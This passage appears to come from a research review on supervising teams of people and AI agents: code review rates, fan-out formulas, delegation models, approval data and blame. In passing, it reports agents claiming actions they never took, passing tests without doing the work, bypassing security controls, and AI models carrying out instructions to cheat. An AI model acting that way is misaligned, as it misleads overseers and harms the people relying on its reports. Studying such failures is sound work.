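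People took part in reviewing almost the same share of agents' submissions as of humans' submissions. On agents' submissions they usually worked alongside an AI reviewer, so the gap between 8% and 25% does not mean that people had largely stopped reviewing agents' work.

Duma and colleagues found that human submissions received about 70% more human review comments each than agents' submissions. They counted a person's comment as human review unless it was an instruction to an AI agent or a command to another automated system. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' submissions, compared with 2% on human submissions.

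Even this comparison has problems. An instruction such as "fix the date format" would count as steering the agent, not as review, though it may come from someone who read the code carefully and found a fault. The human review category includes comments like "thanks" and "looks good to me". A programmer who asked an agent for a change may also have checked it before submitting it, which leaves no trace in the comments. Some of the "human" submissions probably contain AI-written code, although the researchers removed 1,044 that turned out to come from bots or agents.

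Duma and colleagues also report that 61% of agent submissions in a wider set of 33,596 received no review. In projects with both human and agent authors, 29% of agent submissions went unreviewed, compared with 35% of human ones. The high figure for the wider set therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents rather than a habit of ignoring agents' work. Human review is also not a high standard, since Duma and colleagues note that ordinary code review tends to be brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals.

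### Why measures of effort and acceptance disagree

Zhong and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. In the 278,790 review conversations they analysed, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

Both findings can be true, because Zhong and colleagues counted rounds within conversations, while the comparison above covers all submissions, including those nobody discussed. Suppose half of all changes are easy and need one round of review, and half are hard and need three. If reviewers discuss every change by a person, the average conversation lasts two rounds. If they let half of an agent's easy changes through without discussion, the average conversation lasts 2.33 rounds, about 17% more. But the agent's work gets only 175 rounds of review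 per hundred changes, while the person's gets 200.

Reviews may also take more rounds for reasons unrelated to how careful the reviewer is. The agent's code might need more correction, or its first fix might not match what the reviewer asked for. Reviewers may find it easy to ask an agent for small fixes one at a time, but would group their requests to a human colleague to avoid annoying them.

Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the quality of the work and how strict the reviewer is. Suppose 30% of an agent's changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of the faults, while 20% of people's changes are faulty and reviewers catch three-quarters. If reviewers never reject good work, they accept 85% of the changes from each, but about 18% of the agent's accepted changes are faulty, compared with 6% of the people's. A firm that looked only at acceptance rates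 would wrongly conclude that its reviewers check both equally closely.

A fall in acceptance is just as ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 projects under growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The projects accepted work from one-time contributors at a rate 18% lower than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have. The submissions may have become worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter. There is some evidence that reviewers notice faults in agents' work. Duma and colleagues cite research by Gong and colleagues, who found that projects were less likely to accept an agent's change, and took longer to accept it, if its description did not match the code.

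Wiles and colleagues held the work constant, but none of these studies did. A firm could do this for code review by planting faults in code changes, sending the same changes to reviewers under either an agent's or a colleague's name, and counting how many faults they find under each name.

### What reviewers want from AI-authored changes

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers directly. In October 2026 they published a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, all of whom had experience of code review. The respondents did not reject a change just because an AI had written it. Whether they thought it worth reviewing depended on five things:

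- The change is limited in scope.
- Its explanation fits the particular project.
- Someone has tested it beyond the automatic checks.
- The contributor answers questions.
- A known person will look after the code once the project has accepted it.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a change's correctness from its "reviewability", meaning whether a reviewer has enough context and evidence to check it productively. An unexplained change of 2,000 lines might be flawless, but the reviewer has to work out its purpose before she can tell. They call this extra work "reviewability debt". Careless human contributors create it too, but an agent can produce a large, polished and unexplained change in minutes, and reviewers have no more time than before to check it.

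Some software projects have begun to put similar demands in writing. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects they examined on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose that they had used AI.

The survey's scenarios and questions record only what reviewers say they do, and people generally describe themselves as more demanding than they are. A reviewer who says she insists on extra testing may still approve an agent's change without it when she is busy.

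The respondents' answers about newcomers help explain why they want a person behind each change. Reviewing a newcomer's work is partly teaching, and when respondents could not see anyone taking part in the discussion, they said they mentored less and scrutinized the change more, or put it off. Similarly, in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, 84% of managers in the AI tool group were willing to give feedback or coaching to improve the flawed documents, compared with 92% of those who thought a human employee had written them.

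## How many agents and people can one manager supervise?

A manager's span of control is the number of workers, human or AI, she supervises. A firm can add an agent to her team in minutes, so her attention usually limits how many agents she can supervise. The amount of attention each agent needs depends on what supervising it involves.

### The work of overseeing an agent

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than most managers have. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Before giving an agent any task, the developers wrote standing instructions and set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent run, and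 mostly described reviewing the result afterwards.

Reviewing often takes more than one pass. An agent asked to fix one fault may change other parts of the code too, so the developer has to read everything again, and two rounds of corrections mean three reviews. The developers also found the agent's code slower to read than their own because they had not worked through the problem themselves.

To cope, they used four shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues consider necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Each shortcut fails if the agent misbehaves in a particular way, and users report all four kinds of misbehaviour. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They found 6,623 such cases in 23 categories. The table pairs each shortcut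 with the misbehaviour that makes it fail.

| Shortcut | Failure that defeats it | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Departing from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Taking passed tests as proof that the work is right | Passing the check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |
| Skimming the agent's output and summary | Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
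| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Sounding more certain than it should | 3.6% |

In Reddit posts reporting agent failures, the most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while complaints about agents that kept running, wasted resources or stopped too early became more common. Supervisors may now spend less time repeating instructions and more time finding out which agents are stuck. These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Reddit users also tend to post about what annoys them, and about three-quarters of the posts came from three coding forums.

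Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios showing five of the 23 failures. The failures users rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be ones they expected to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and many were imagining it rather than recalling it. But if the users are right, the time a manager spends on visible problems is a poor guide to how much supervision her agents need.

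A manager's memory of failures is also unreliable. When the researchers first asked 73 participants to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and how much attention it then needs:

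fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1.

Suppose an invoice agent runs for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of checking and new instructions. While it runs, the manager can attend to five other agents in turn, so her fan-out is 6. If checking and new instructions take 10 minutes, her fan-out falls to 3.5. To get back to 6, the agents would have to run for 50 minutes unattended.

The agents may also have to wait for her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising four simulated military drones. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one, or because the operator had not noticed that it needed help. They added this delay to the formula:

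fan-out = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1.

If each invoice agent waits 3 minutes on average, the manager's fan-out falls from 6 to about 4. In the drone study, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because drones waited while operators had not noticed a problem. Even for highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

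They describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. They also cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If each agent needs 5 minutes of a manager's time in every 30, she is busy all the time with six agents and 67% of the time with four.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated robots, performance levelled off at about eight robots per person. Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

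### What the formula leaves out

A manager has to guess how long she can safely leave an invoice agent alone, because it keeps producing tidy memos even after it starts matching bills to the wrong orders. A robot's operator can at least see when it has hit a rock and stopped. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. In a test, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, both overestimated it. The paper's new model predicts a larger shortfall the more the operator misjudges the robot. A manager may interrupt good work because she trusts an agent too little, or have hours of bad work to undo because she trusts it too much.

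Attention time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. The first two steps take longer with more robots. They think regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Regaining context is harder when the robots differ, because the operator has to remember what each one can do. A manager who moves from an invoice agent to a contract agent and then to a clerk's disputed bill has the same problem.

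The formula also assumes that the supervisor has nothing else to do. In a mixed team, people need time for coaching, disagreements, questions and performance reviews. Suppose three clerks take up 30% of the manager's week. If she should be busy no more than 70% of the time, she has 40% left for agents, and each agent that needs 5 minutes in every 30 takes about 17%. The manager whose fan-out was 6 can therefore supervise three people and two agents. If the firm gives her four more agents, she will probably cut her time with the clerks first, because coaching is easier to postpone than a payment run.

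Finally, the formula includes how long a manager spends checking work, but not whether she finds errors. A 5-minute check that misses most errors counts as much as one that catches them all. If her team produces more than she can check, she also has to decide whose work to look at.

### How to divide a hundred checks

Suppose three clerks together produce 60 items a week, 5% of them wrong, and four agents together produce 800, 2% of them wrong. The team makes 19 errors a week on average, 3 by the clerks and 16 by the agents. Their manager has time to check 100 items and catches 70% of the errors in them. The table compares two ways of using her time, assuming she picks the agent items at random.

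| What she checks | Clerks' errors found | Agents' errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 clerk items and 40 agent items | 2.1 | 0.56 | 2.66 |
| 100 agent items | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If all errors cost the same, she should check the clerks' work first, even though the agents make most of the errors, because each check of a clerk's item is 2.5 times as likely to find one. She should check the agents' items first only if an agent's error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a clerk's, for example because the agents handle the largest payments.

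Either way, more than 16 of the 19 errors get through. Being more careful would help only a little, because she checks less than an eighth of the team's work. Even if she found every error in the 100 items she checks, she would catch at most 3.8.

The calculation changes if the agents' errors have a common cause. Suppose one faulty matching rule produces all 16. Finding one of them can lead her to the rule, and then she can correct the rest. If she checks n of the 800 agent items, her chance of finding at least one error is about

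1 − (1 − 0.7n/800)¹⁶.

The chance of finding at least one of the agents' errors is 77% with 100 checks and 43% with 40. If finding one error lets the manager correct all 16, checking only agent items fixes an average of 12.3 errors a week, compared with 9.1 if she checks all the clerks' work and 40 agent items. In this case, she should use all her checks on the agents' work. Correcting the rule also prevents the same errors the following week.

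These chances assume that she has an independent 70% chance of noticing the fault each time she meets it. If there is instead a 70% chance that she always notices this kind of fault and a 30% chance that she never does, her chances of finding it fall to about 62% with 100 checks and 39% with 40. She may also find the fault only after some of the money has gone. She can then identify the other bad payments but may not be able to recover them.

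A real team's errors probably fall between these extremes. Copies of one agent share many faults, but some of their failures are due to chance. A manager who knows only the error rates can't tell which plan is better, so she needs to record the cause of each error she finds. If the last ten agent errors had ten different causes, she should go back to checking the clerks first.

### When cheaper work becomes worse work

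This section has so far assumed that agents do a fixed amount of work. In practice, a worker often decides whether to use an agent, and she may weigh the effort she saves differently than her employer would. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), an ICML paper, models this choice. In the model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and accept the result, or hand it to an AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

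Write p_w for the chance that she gets the task right on her own, p_a for the AI's chance, and φ for the share of the AI's errors that she catches. If she delegates, the chance of a right result is

p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w.

Let L be the amount by which this falls short of p_w, and S the effort she saves after allowing for checking and redoing. The difference between success and failure is worth V_W to her and V_I to the firm. The firm bears only a fraction ξ of the cost of her effort, for instance through pay. She gains from delegating if S is greater than V_W × L. The firm loses if ξS is less than V_I × L. Delegation therefore pays for her and harms the firm when

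V_W × L < S < V_I × L ÷ ξ.

Reducing the effort of execution lowers the quality of work, which Huang and colleagues define as its net value to the firm, when three conditions all hold. First, the AI with a person checking it must be less reliable than that person working alone, so that L is positive. Second, the effort she saves must be worth more to her than avoiding the added risk of failure. Third, the firm must lose more from the added failures than it gains from her saved effort.

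In the paper's main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time. V_W is 14, V_I is 26 and ξ is 0.3. The table uses these values for a task that takes her 3 units of effort. Gains are relative to her doing the task herself.

| What she does | Right results | Gain to her | Gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | – | – |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 1.6 | −1.7 |
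| Delegates and catches 56% of the AI's errors | 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The worker in the last row is good at spotting the AI's errors, so checking is worth the effort. A worker who is bad at spotting them gains so little from checking that she skips it, and the firm gets the result in the middle row. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between good and bad checkers, even if everyone behaves rationally and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

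As in Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI can lead to worse results. Suppose someone is poor at checking the AI's work and needs 1.5 units of effort to do a task herself. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the added risk outweighs the effort saved, so she does the task herself and gets 75% of results right. If the AI improves to 65%, she hands over everything without checking, and the share of right results falls to 65%.

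However, this risk does not apply where the agent is already more reliable than the person, because L is then negative and the firm gains in this model even if nobody checks. Leading agents already do better than many people on technical office tasks, so the risk is most relevant to work that agents still do badly, such as keeping confidences.

The model treats each task separately, but Huang and colleagues also consider a worker with limited time. If the limit is tight enough, she can't do the task herself or check it thoroughly, which pushes her towards delegating with little or no checking. A manager with too many agents is in the same position, even if she is good at spotting errors.

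Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician diagnosing 38 cases to show how a firm could estimate the model's parameters. They don't present this as a test of the model. The clinician was right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with an AI's help, and took about a third less time with the help. The AI alone was right in 14. The difference of two cases between the clinician's results could easily be chance.

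### How often users approve and interrupt

The best large-scale data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which records how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

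Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. In fan-out terms, these users leave the agent unattended for longer and focus their attention where they think the agent needs it.

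This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the new method catches as many errors. Interruptions may have risen partly because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without needing to interrupt. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases, they were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many users were not leaving the agent alone for long. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

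People are less involved in agents' work on harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them. An agent can partly make up for the lower involvement by asking for help, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question takes the supervisor's attention, though answering it may be much quicker than redoing the work.

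When people have to approve each step, they rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This is not necessarily careless, because most of the requests were probably for harmless routine commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. They may have disliked a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, but they suggest that people engage more when judging an approach than when approving one command after another. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the high approval rate.

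Reading an agent's plan at the start may be a better use of five minutes than approving fifty steps, but the manager still has to check that the agent followed the plan.

### Mental fatigue

Supervising AI can also wear people out. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those using AI said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

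According to a summary by Particle News, workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did less. People said their productivity rose with a second and third AI tool but fell beyond three. "Brain fry" was associated with 39% more major errors. If overseeing more agents tires a manager, she takes longer over each check or catches less, so a calculation based on her first hour will overstate her capacity.

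The survey can't establish cause, because overworked people may take on more AI tools to keep up and may make more mistakes anyway. The 14% includes anyone who had ever had the experience, so it doesn't measure how many have it regularly. The limit of three refers to tools, not agents, and someone can run many agents through one tool.

Managers seem to suffer less than the staff who use AI most. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, compared with about 9% among managers and leaders. Managers may pace themselves better, or fewer of them may have been overseeing agents closely. As more of them take on close oversight, their rate could rise towards that of software developers.

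### One engineer with fifty agents

Some companies report spans far larger than any in the drone studies. In December 2026 Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon Web Services' agent product Kiro, said that one engineer on her team might have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). The figure comes from the team that builds and sells the tool, and it is a maximum rather than an average.

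An engineer who supervises 50 agents over an eight-hour day has 9.6 minutes a day for each agent if she does nothing else, and less than 7 if she spends 70% of her time supervising. By the fan-out formula, each agent would have to run unattended for 49 minutes for every minute of her attention. That may be possible because some agents plan the work and others write, review or fix the code, so the engineer may need to check only the final output. She is then relying on agents to check other agents, and they may share the same faults.

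Kam's team also does much of the work before the agents run. Engineers decide how to divide the task and write down shared conventions, because otherwise an agent produces work that suits its own part but causes problems elsewhere. They give the most thought to decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as how the product's memory works, and move quickly on add-ons that are easy to undo. The article advises tracking how often a team has to undo changes or repeat instructions, rather than how much code it produces. Low rates of both would be better evidence that a span of 50 works than the number of agents running.

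*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from another Kiro team, gives a more detailed example. It describes an agent that investigates alarms in the system that runs Kiro's AI models. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, with the evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on duty read it, weighed the decision and typed one sentence.

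The agent can work alone for so long partly because it can do little damage. It only reads information in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can require approval for the rest. Each correction also saves engineers attention later, because the system stores it and supplies it to every future session. The agent links each claim to the query that produced it, so engineers can check the evidence without repeating the investigation, although they may not open the links when working at three in the morning.

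A finance manager might supervise dozens of agents that only look up records and gather evidence. She could safely supervise far fewer that schedule payments, because those agents can do more harm while she is looking elsewhere.

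## Who gets the blame when a mixed team makes a mistake?

A manager who can check only a fraction of her team's work will miss some errors, and when one is found, people look for somebody to blame. Whom they blame affects what the firm fixes. If the finance team pays a supplier twice and everyone blames the clerk who forwarded the invoice, the firm may not fix the faulty invoice-matching rule.

### What people look for

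When people decide how much to blame someone, they consider whether the person caused the harm, had control over it, intended it, and was free to do otherwise. The clerk helped cause the double payment by forwarding the duplicate, but he had little control if he could not see earlier payments. His colleagues would judge him much more harshly if he knew about the duplicate and had a friend at the supplier, and more leniently if the manager had ordered him to forward everything by noon.

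Orders and narrow roles reduce blame because they leave a person fewer choices. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this and gives the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the mechanics took less blame than the executives who had pressured them.

This way of thinking does not fit AI agents well. An agent can cause a double payment, but it works within instructions and limits that people wrote, and few people would say it meant any harm. Observers looking for someone who could have chosen differently may therefore blame the nearest human.

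### Sharing responsibility with an AI

Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants from an online research panel read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants then read that an internal audit had found a mistake by the team, but not which member was at fault. They used sliders to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two. Some imagined being the human team member ("self" in the table), while others judged a stranger.

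| Study and sample | Mistake | Who judged | Human's share, AI teammate | Human's share, human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified customer finances | Outsider | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2 (same sample) | Wrong file numbers | Outsider | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
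| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Outsider | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 (same sample) | Discriminatory lending | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper also prints an average of 64.6, which would make the difference 13.2.)

The human's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI teammate every time, but people did not always blame themselves more than the machine. In Study 1, participants put slightly more than half of the responsibility on an AI teammate, compared with 59 points on a human colleague.

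Participants also disagreed more when the teammate was an AI. In Study 1, the standard deviation of the answers was 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one. Answers spread evenly along the slider would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many participants with an AI teammate must have put nearly all the responsibility on one side or the other. A manager's team may likewise disagree about who is responsible for a mistake involving an agent.

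Perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seemed to act independently, explained part of the effect. In Study 2, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points that the human received on average. In Study 4, participants thought the AI was less able to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan, but these ratings of perceived mind did not predict how they divided responsibility. Study 3 also ruled out the idea that people take responsibility because AI threatens their self-worth, since those who felt more threatened took less.

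The evidence for autonomy is weaker than the contrast with mind suggests. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it. Participants rated it just after dividing the responsibility, on similar sliders that also compared the two team members, so some may have been trying to keep their answers consistent. The questions about mind used a different scale and concerned only the teammate. No study measured both autonomy and mind.

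The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all the cases were imaginary and set in a bank. Someone whose job was actually at risk might try harder to blame the machine. Participants also couldn't use the sliders to blame the bank, the AI's supplier or the manager who had paired the human with the AI, so the results don't show how much blame the manager would receive.

Nyilasy and colleagues write that the extra human responsibility could be unfair, but could also prevent gaps in which nobody feels responsible. Their results suggest that a gap remains, because the person in a mixed pair accepts more responsibility than either person in a human pair, but less than the two combined. In Study 4, a person with a human teammate accepted 45 of the 100 points of responsibility. If the teammate would accept the same, the two together accept about 91. A person with an AI teammate accepted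 56, and the AI cannot take responsibility for the other 44.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the crumple zones in cars, which absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because its human operator takes the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and coolant drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

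Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they acted on misleading information, while the people who had designed the control room or ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe attracted less attention. A manager who approves a duplicate payment on a screen that hides earlier payments is in much the same position.

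Automation does not always shift blame onto operators. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and reporters and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known. People may therefore be more likely to blame an operator when an accident becomes widely known before anyone has investigated it. But Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators are blamed.

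*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants judged imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved, participants blamed the standby driver, and about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

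In other crashes, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the human more, by about 11 to 24 points depending on the study and on which was the main driver. A machine driving alone received an average rating of 76, but one that made the same error with a human on standby received 60. These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and the car and its manufacturer are treated as one. The difference did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

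The double payment resembles the case in which both drivers erred, because the invoice agent recommended paying twice and the manager failed to stop it. If people judge office mistakes as they judge driving mistakes, they will blame her more than the agent. If she had overruled a correct recommendation, only she would have erred, and they would have blamed her about as much as if the team had no AI.

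### Blaming the machine, or hiding behind it

Other evidence suggests that AI can shift blame away from people. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers at firms that list AI agents on their organizational charts accepted less accountability when they thought an AI employee had drafted the documents.

People can also react less strongly to a harmful decision when a machine makes it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, but this did not reduce the workers' motivation or their sense of fairness. They reacted less emotionally to an AI's evaluation than to a person's. A manager who wanted to underpay her staff might therefore face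 less anger if she left the ratings to an AI.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants either divide some money themselves or delegate the choice to someone else. Those who lost out from an unfair division punished a participant who had delegated the choice much less than one who had made it directly. Delegating to a machine may protect people from blame less reliably. In *Rage Against the Machine* (2018), Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people hesitated to delegate tasks affecting a third party to a machine, and that observers viewed those who did rather critically.

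Delegation may also make it easier for people to excuse themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten private die rolls, and paid them more for higher numbers. When participants made the reports themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

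- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for every possible roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can get a dishonest result without asking for it. This explanation is an inference, since they measured cheating and not blame. But the results support it, because a machine did the reporting in all three groups and honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit.

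When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a second task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, Köbis and colleagues found that people intended a machine to declare slightly less of their income (83%) than they intended a human agent to declare (85%).

The agents themselves differed far more. Across the two tasks, human agents fully carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money, compared with about 60% to 95% for AI models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Explicitly banning misreporting in the task at hand reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

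A finance manager might tell an AI agent to keep the number of late payments down, and the agent might do so by changing the due dates. She could truthfully say she never asked for that. A clerk with the same target might refuse, or at least ask whether she really wanted the dates changed, which would make it harder for her to claim ignorance later.

Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when artificial agents acted for them in a game where a group could lose its money if members contributed too little.

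### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less once one considers who is judging, what the AI replaces, how clear the roles are and what kind of harm occurred.

People judge themselves more leniently than outsiders do, but this does not explain why AI sometimes attracts blame and sometimes deflects it. In Study 4 by Nyilasy and colleagues, outsiders gave the human with an AI teammate 64 points, while people imagining themselves in that position gave themselves 56. Replacing a human teammate with an AI added 9 or 10 points in both cases. The study did not test real managers deciding whether to blame a subordinate or an AI agent. A manager who chose the agent herself has a reason to blame the subordinate, while one whose head office imposed it may prefer to blame the agent.

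What the AI replaces probably matters more. Most people see an AI as less independent than a colleague, so replacing a colleague with an AI makes the remaining human look like the one who made the choices. An AI employee seems more independent than a spreadsheet, so calling a tool an employee could have the opposite effect. This would reconcile the bank studies with part of the Wiles result. But managers at firms that list agents also took less accountability for an AI employee's documents than for a human employee's, which this explanation does not predict. That result is statistically weak, and reviewing a subordinate's finished work is different from sharing a task with a teammate.

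Unclear roles might account for the rest. In the bank studies, participants did not know who had made the mistake or who could overrule whom. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if the AI had broad authority or if procedures tightly constrained the human. They did not test this, although they could have done so by adding a sentence or two to the same scenario.

The kind of harm seems to matter least. In Study 2, having an AI teammate raised the human's share of the blame by 11 points for a clerical filing error and by 13 or 14 for falsifying customers' finances, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filing error made another team work overtime, so a mistake that harmed nobody might produce a different result.

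Most likely, people blame the human when the AI looks like a constrained assistant, and blame the AI more when the firm presents it as a worker with its own job. No experiment has varied all four factors together, and none of these studies followed a real office mistake from discovery to punishment.

### Less credit for the same work

People who use AI can also lose credit when the work goes well. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did. These judgements also affected assessments of job candidates. In an early version of the hiring task, presented in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif and colleagues, 2024), evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI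 users less often.

Reviewers can penalize workers for using AI even when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers the same code with different accounts of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they thought the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

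Workers who use AI may also be paid less. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) found that participants gave real bonuses averaging $2.28 to workers who had used AI, 30% less than the $3.27 they gave to those who had not. When participants divided a dollar between two workers, they gave the AI user 35 cents and the other worker 65. But help from another person raised a worker's pay. A later version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies and 4,956 participants. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower pay to beliefs that AI users put in less effort and contribute less of the core idea. Workers who kept creative control of the main task recovered most of the lost pay.

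If AI cuts a five-hour job to one hour, a firm that pays for effort has a defensible reason to pay less, but a firm that pays for results does not. The participants also judged individual pieces of work, mostly without having known the workers for a long time, as a manager would.

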